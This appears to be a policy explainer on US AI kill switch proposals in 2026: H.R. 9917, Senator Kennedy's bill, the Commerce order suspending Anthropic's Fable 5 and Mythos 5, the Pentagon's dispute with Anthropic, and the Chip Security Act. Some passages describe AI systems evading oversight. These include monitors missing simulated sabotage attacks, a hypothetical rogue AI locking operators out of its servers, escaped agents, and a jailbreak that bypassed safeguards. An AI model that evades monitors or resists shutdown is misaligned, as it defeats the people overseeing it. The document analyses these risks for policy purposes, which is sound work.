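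His complaint about speed had some merit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that Kennedy would introduce the bill the next day, so he was apparently asking the Senate to pass it as soon as he introduced it. A hearing could have clarified what "advanced" meant and whether a hospital would have any duties. Kennedy could answer that Congress had already had enough time. Fox News noted that Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, had met technology executives three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and that Congress had since added no guardrails to AI development.

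Paul's prescription example is a better argument for a precise definition than for having no law. The House bill would not cover a doctor who used an AI prescribing tool, because the practice would not earn $500 million by selling access to it. The bill might cover a search company that built a very large model into its product. But a shutdown duty would be less strange there than Paul implied, since the company could turn off the AI feature and keep showing ordinary search results.

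Kennedy's design also removed the objection that a government might abuse the switch, since no official would have held it, but that was not enough to get the bill through. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything about AI. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two others before the Senate that month: a safety bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent. Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced with him, would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, whereas Kennedy's bill would let companies build any system they could turn off.

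### Abuse of the power to shut down

Unlike Kennedy's bill, the House bill raises the question of political abuse. The Next Web pointed out that it would give control of the switch to a department run by the Trump administration, which had barred Anthropic from federal use and called the company "radical left". The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and Anthropic has sued. An administration in such a dispute would be tempted to find that a covered incident had occurred.

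The bill gives companies some protection. The Secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and a company can challenge an order in court. A court could strike down an order based on no incident at all, but it would have more difficulty striking down one based on a trivial incident, because the bill defines lost control so broadly that an ordinary malfunction may qualify. The main limit would then be the proportionality requirement, and a company would have to argue that the order violated it while its product was offline.

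The Secretary may order any of the actions that companies must be able to take, and so could abuse the power without ordering a shutdown. For example, an order could require a company to suspend particular users whom the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law. A suspended user might be a newspaper or a political campaign, and it would have no right of appeal under the bill. Such an order would attract less attention than a shutdown and cost the company less to obey, so the company might not contest it.

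Lieu argues that the government needs a "clear authority and process", and his office describes the June order as an awkward use of export law. A statute with defined triggers and access to a court would be better than improvisation. But the bill does not limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use them to shut down a model. There would be less reason to worry about abuse if the bill made its procedure the only way to stop a domestic AI service.

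H.R. 9917 only partly answers the questions that Lisa Klaassen and Frazier raised about kill switches in Lawfare. It is clear about who would use the switch but less clear about what the switch would shut off, since it lists possible actions without defining shutting down a system. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because one definition covers both a catastrophe and an agent's misbehaviour with a settings file. The bill would meet much of this criticism if it let the government order a full shutdown only in cases of serious harm or an imminent threat of it. Lesser incidents could still lead to a report or a temporary limit.

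Foreign customers have a similar fear. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want American AI agents if their makers had to keep a remote kill switch ready, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives to American technology. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" over US technology (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill would make the diplomats' task harder. But foreign customers are already dependent, because American companies can cut them off now, and in June the government showed that it could cause such a cutoff without a kill switch law.

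### Harm to services and the risk of attack

A shutdown would also hurt businesses that rely on the model. The Washington Examiner commentary, by writers who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, predicts that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to infrastructure only when it writes its rules. The section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement, so the Secretary could order a model offline without first asking which hospitals or power companies used it. The company would not have to warn them in advance either. Keeping a current list of critical customers and checking it before any order would reduce the danger, as would requiring those customers to maintain a fallback.

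The damage done by a shutdown also depends on how much is shut down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many. It recommends finding the least disruptive step that will halt the incident, which means first establishing where the incident comes from and who controls the relevant equipment. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several organisations to act together. H.R. 9917 is better suited to the first case, because its orders go only to the covered company responsible for the system and not to the outside firms whose servers an escaped agent might be using.

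The Washington Examiner piece opens with a more extreme case, in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless. One that worked at another level, such as the network or the power supply, might still work, although officials could not count on it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system quickly. The agent might also be hard to locate, and in two recent events backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The Examiner's example therefore shows that a kill switch may fail, but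 it does not support the headline's claim that a kill switch would cause the disaster.

CyberScoop argues that a mandatory switch is dangerous for a different reason, because it is a backdoor. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The flaw is also a weak precedent, because the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access, not that outsiders could exploit it.

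A more important difference is that under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, without the government getting any access to the company's computers. Companies that host their own models already have most of the required abilities, and they would not have to ship weakened agents to their customers, as CyberScoop implies.

A single control that stops everything is convenient for the company, but it remains a security risk. An attacker who obtained it could take a major AI service offline, and perhaps the services built on it. Scattered administrative powers are harder for an attacker to use all at once. Companies can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by keeping the control separate from the systems it stops, though each extra approval slows the shutdown. The bill leaves CISA and the companies to balance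 security against speed.

CyberScoop also thinks Congress should wait until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has finished its security standards for AI agents. That is a good reason to give CISA more than 90 days to write its rules, but a weaker one to postpone the law, since Congress could pass a general duty now and let the technical requirements follow the standards.

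### Supporters and companies

The bill's supporters deny that it would slow the industry down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust companies that can control their agents. Lieu compared the bill to crash testing and said it would not slow model development. But cars are crash-tested before they go on sale, while his bill deals with systems that already exist. The comparison would better fit the stricter follow-up bill he promised for after the summer recess, which The Next Web says would apply before deployment.

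Rep. Ted Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll was about whether companies should be able to stop their systems. It does not show that 86% would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, which is the more disputed half of the bill.

The sponsors' list of supporters includes only advocacy groups, with no AI developers or industry associations. Roll Call's report on the bill quotes two of those groups in favour but no company for or against. It includes OpenAI's promise of "stronger protections around future training and evaluations", but that promise was about the break-in, not the legislation. According to DW, companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to show new AI tools to the US authorities before release. That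 agreement is voluntary and does not require a kill switch, so it does not show that any of them supports one.

Anthropic's public remarks come closest to a position. In its statement on the June order, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) links to a report that an Anthropic co-founder had indicated an emergency off button could become mandatory. Neither remark endorses H.R. 9917, which seems unlikely to meet the standards Anthropic set out in June. Anthropic wanted a transparent and fair process, with decisions grounded in technical facts. The bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, sends the first appeal to the official who made the decision, and sets no standard of evidence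 for finding that an incident has occurred.

OpenAI has meanwhile built much of what the bill would require. Control Room has a 35-second limit for halting output and a 30-minute limit for staff to rule out a false alarm. Both are stricter than anything in the bill, which sets no time limit for stopping a system. They also apply to research, where the July break-in began. But OpenAI's system is voluntary, so the company can change it at any time, and no outsider has a right to know if it does. A law could set a maximum time to stop and require independent tests without giving any official the power to order a shutdown. Kennedy's bill comes close to that model but still drew an objection.

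The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, so a shutdown capability does not help against attacks that nobody notices. The quality of the monitoring therefore matters as much as the speed of the switch. Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes a test in which the company ran 40 simulated attacks against its monitoring ten times each. Half were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed.

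### The White House and the next Congress

President Trump has spoken of stopping dangerous machines as if the means already existed. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said, in remarks that Axios took as a hint at kill switch technology. His administration's formal policy has relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to volunteer for tests of their models' hacking abilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. In early August the White House invited AI companies to discuss a framework for those reviews. None of this commits the president to either bill. The administration seems willing to stop a model when it chooses to, judging by its June order against Anthropic. Rubio's instructions to diplomats suggest that it would prefer not to publicize this power.

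Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill before the end of the year. By early December Congress had not passed it, and the House version on record is still the one he introduced in July. The bill also competes with other proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already announced what Politico called a "very different plan" for similar risks. A bipartisan group of six lawmakers wants independent security audits of the most powerful models, and Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced his own kill switch bill.

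Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu, who was vice-chair of the House Democratic Caucus when he introduced his bill (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026), may find it easier to try again after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms. A new bill would still have to pass the Senate, where Kennedy found little interest, and be signed by the president, whose own department would control the kill switch.

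## Who could switch off Anthropic's models

Two US government departments clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over the power to stop its models. In March the Pentagon blacklisted the company, partly because officials feared it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In June the Commerce Department issued an export order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic could shut off its public models within hours, but it told a court under oath that it could not stop the copies the military was using.

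### The June order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm that Friday. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter (News Times, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

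Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

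If those tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Officials could still have worried that one bypass meant there were others, which would unlock more of the model's hacking ability. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation. He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

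The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic therefore probably knew before Friday evening that the government was unhappy, but it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

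Anthropic also had no time to comply selectively, because the order took effect at once. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might break the rules if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to either model. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept some American businesses online by having them vouch for their users, but it could hardly have done the same for the general public.

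Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had come back first despite having fewer safeguards, which suggests that officials cared at least as much about who was using a model as about what it could do.

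### What Anthropic conceded and what customers lost

Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak was serious, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, dedicated research teams and a share of its computing power for government testing. Some of this continued work already under way. Lutnick described the result as an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks".

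Anthropic made concessions without getting a promise that the government would not repeat the order. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick kept the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the government's ability to turn off its models at will was a risk to the sale. A company in that position has reason to settle quickly, so its concessions are weak evidence that the order was justified.

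The documented harm to customers is smaller than the phrase "global kill switch" implies. Anthropic spoke of recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Firms whose software moved automatically to the newest model were the most exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, reroute it, and check that no reseller was still passing requests to a suspended model. It added that switching to another model might require fresh testing, or a review of promises the clients had made to their own customers. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more damage, but it is hard to estimate how much from the June episode.

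### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a proposed rule or inviting comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of one to restrict an AI model.

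Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out several problems with the legal basis for Lutnick's order. He cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also did not identify any military use that the models made possible.

A more basic question is whether a customer who uses a model receives an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 sees only the answers to their prompts, not the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

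The government's best reply is that access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. But the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from one. Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to do so if they thought existing law already covered it.

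Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. By then, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had also objected to the process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic must do to regain access, and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

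At the July hearing, Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed companies to the voluntary testing in the president's June executive order, and said they now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed away. That threat means the testing is not entirely voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone.

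Both sides of the kill switch debate can cite this episode. Supporters can point out that officials already have the power to shut down a model, and that a statute would at least put conditions on it. Opponents can reply that the same administration would control the new switch, and that it has already used its existing power on disputed evidence against a company it disliked. The supporters' argument depends on the statute replacing the private letters, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not do.

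### The Pentagon's fear of a hidden switch

In the earlier dispute, the government worried that Anthropic might turn off a model the military needed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

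On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" followed on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He said the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors. He also argued that the company's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto".

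Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, responded in a sworn declaration that once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the military asks it. The company cannot patch a deployed model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract. Claude Gov does have a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

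The government produced no evidence against this. It later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was about trust. Officials said a company that criticised them in the press might one day deliver a sabotaged model.

A supplier can limit what a model does without remote access, because any refusals trained into the model are present in every copy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A military user could run into a similar refusal at a bad moment even if nobody had switched the model off. The remedy is to test a model before installing it. The Pentagon already did this, and its lawyers never explained why those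 tests would miss a hidden limit.

Michael's best evidence for a veto was a meeting in December 2025. He said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. No commander would want to make that call during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason to buy from someone else. But Anthropic's veto was only legal, and the company could not have enforced it by shutting the model down, so a commander who ignored the contract would still have had a working model.

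### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under a military procurement law was unlawful. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not open arguments by a supplier about contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

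Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, the day the company received its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Thayer would defer more to the Pentagon's judgement, but that email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was hostile.

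The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a separate 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. By two votes to one, it held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough justification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On that view, a supplier cannot save its contract by proving it has no kill switch. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range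 of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin struck down Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. Axios expected the government to appeal her decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

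### Whoever runs the servers can stop the model

The June withdrawal is strong evidence that a developer can stop a frontier model it hosts. It did not test whether this would work if the company or the models resisted, since the company was willing to comply and neither model was trying to stay online.

The Pentagon case shows the limits of Anthropic's ability to switch off its models. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, but by its own sworn account it had no more control over the military's copies than over an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. The military could switch off the copies itself, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered their removal within 180 days. That deadline is a useful measure of the department's dependence on Claude. The department called Claude an unacceptable danger but gave itself up to six months to replace it, while Anthropic's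 public customers had a few hours in June.

A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of their models would therefore give Anthropic the power that the Pentagon said it could not tolerate. Lawmakers could avoid this by putting the duty on whoever operates the model, as Montana's original bill did. The military would then control the off switch for its own copies, which would satisfy the Pentagon but would not reassure people who worry about how the Pentagon uses the model.

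### Foreign buyers

The June order made no exception for allies. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models. Axios described uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss, but did not name them.

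Foreign partners also waited longer for access. Anthropic said the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. On the day the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the US government about expanding access to its international partners.

Switching to another American supplier would not remove the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, Rubio asked diplomats to push back on talk of a kill switch. Their case was therefore difficult to make, especially because Kessler had just told Congress about the tools available to his bureau.

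A foreign government that wants protection from a shutdown could ask for what the Pentagon had, a copy on its own servers that neither Anthropic nor Washington could turn off remotely. That copy would include the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export controls of anything in the dispute, so Washington could refuse the licence. Foreign buyers would then be left with models from other countries or open-weight models. For many uses, a slightly weaker model that nobody else can switch off may be the better choice, and each buyer that chooses one puts another system beyond the reach of any American shutdown law.

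## Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

Foreign customers have a similar worry about AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification, a check that an exported AI chip is where its export licence says it is. This would help officials tell whether smugglers have taken any chips to China. That July a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and never should. Much of the argument over the bill has still been about kill switches, partly because a chip that can prove where it is could also be programmed to stop working if it is in the wrong place.

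### Why Congress wanted checks on exported chips

An export licence governs a chip's first delivery, but the buyer can move or resell it afterwards. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 a chip, closer to the price of a whole server, so the 600 items may have been servers with several chips each.

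The total size of the smuggling trade is uncertain. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. FDD Action (2026), which also lobbied for the bill, argued that such chips power Chinese companies' AI models. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, was more worried about the Chinese military.

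Location checks would not stop Chinese developers from using advanced chips remotely in other countries, because the chips stay where they are and would pass the check. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

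### How a ping shows where a chip is

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most 150,000 × *t* km from the server.

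Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so the chip must be within 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip is not there. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the realistic limit to 1,000 km. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. At fibre speed, that precision requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre.

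A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can cause the same delay as distance. The chip must also sign its reply, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer for a chip in China. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could still do this.

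A chip that misses a ping keeps working, so the check alone does not disable it. Geofencing, in which a chip works only inside an approved area, would need an additional firmware rule that makes the chip stop working.

### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It lists seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version.

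Huizenga has revised the text repeatedly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, shows changes to the original. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the version he offered in June 2026 for the annual defence bill. All the deadlines in the table run from the day the bill becomes law.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
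|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Exported chips must have it within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, chips need a mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" |
| On-site audits | Not mentioned | One acceptable mechanism | One acceptable mechanism |
| Ping-based checks | Not mentioned | One acceptable mechanism, run through software or firmware | One acceptable mechanism, run through software or firmware |
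| Reporting | Within 180 days, licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Same duty, within one year | Commerce's rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
| Kill switch and geofencing | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Study removed; bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing | Bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |
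| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The part of the original bill most relevant to the dispute over kill switches was a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function. That could mean slowing a chip down or making it useless, and either would be built-in disablement. The bill did not require anyone to install such a feature, but people had some reason to see it as a step towards a kill switch. Huizenga's July draft removed the study about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia.

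The duty to verify location has also become narrower. The July 2025 draft would have required licence holders to report a chip found anywhere other than the location on its licence. The 2026 amendment focuses on diversion to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds. If a company moved its chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, the check might not cover the move.

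The reporting requirement is weaker too. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 directed Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). By June, the bill used "may" instead. If Commerce chose not to require reports, the chipmaker and its customer could be the only ones who knew about a failed check.

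Rehman's main complaint is that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring any at short notice, so a company could hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. One smuggling prosecution supports this concern. According to the Washington Examiner, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Dummy servers might fool an auditor who counts boxes, but they cannot sign a reply to a ping. Using both audits and pings would be stronger than using either alone, but the bill lets Commerce accept audits without pings.

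One practical reason for the choice is that some data centres are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, so they cannot answer a ping. The bill accepts audits for these sites, or regular statements from a trusted operator that it can account for all its chips.

### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to satisfy American export limits. The US government had stopped H20 sales in April and had agreed to let them resume only in July. The regulator gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and unnamed American experts who had described tracking and remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips as mature technology.

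The bill had not passed, so it could not have required Nvidia to add anything to the H20s on sale in China. The regulator was treating a proposal in Congress as grounds to distrust existing products. It may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, so the summons is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers feared.

Nvidia soon responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It gives several arguments against hardware that lets someone disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent". It doesn't mention China or location verification.

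Nvidia first argues that much depends on its chips, which are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic management systems and self-driving cars. This argument applies only to remote disablement, because if a location check wrongly reported a chip as missing, the owner would have to answer questions but the machine would keep running. The bill also excludes chips not meant for data centres, which would leave out games consoles and many of Nvidia's other examples.

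The security argument is that a built-in control is a vulnerability and a single point of failure. This is a serious objection to remote disablement, because someone who stole the right key might be able to stop a great many chips at once. It is a weaker objection to location checks, because an attacker who broke into a landmark server might learn where chips were, or make them seem to have disappeared, but could not stop them. Some risk remains, since any new software can contain mistakes. The 2026 amendment directs Commerce to consider whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

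Nvidia adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. It cites the quick response of governments and industry to Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in computer processors. But a deliberate feature is a vulnerability only if the wrong people can use it, and Nvidia still has to show that for each design. Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, which is as weak a precedent here as it is for the AI Kill Switch Act.

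The lack of consent is a better argument against location checks. Nvidia has no objection to phone features such as remote wiping, because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A location check would not disable the chip, but it would have to be compulsory, because a smuggler would turn off an optional one. The bill partly meets this objection by not requiring physical changes to the hardware, but it does not give the owner a right to refuse.

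Finally, Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The same concern applies to location checks, since foreign buyers may also dislike having their chips tracked. So only the arguments about consent and trust are strong objections to a publicly known location check.

### The Center for AI Safety's answer

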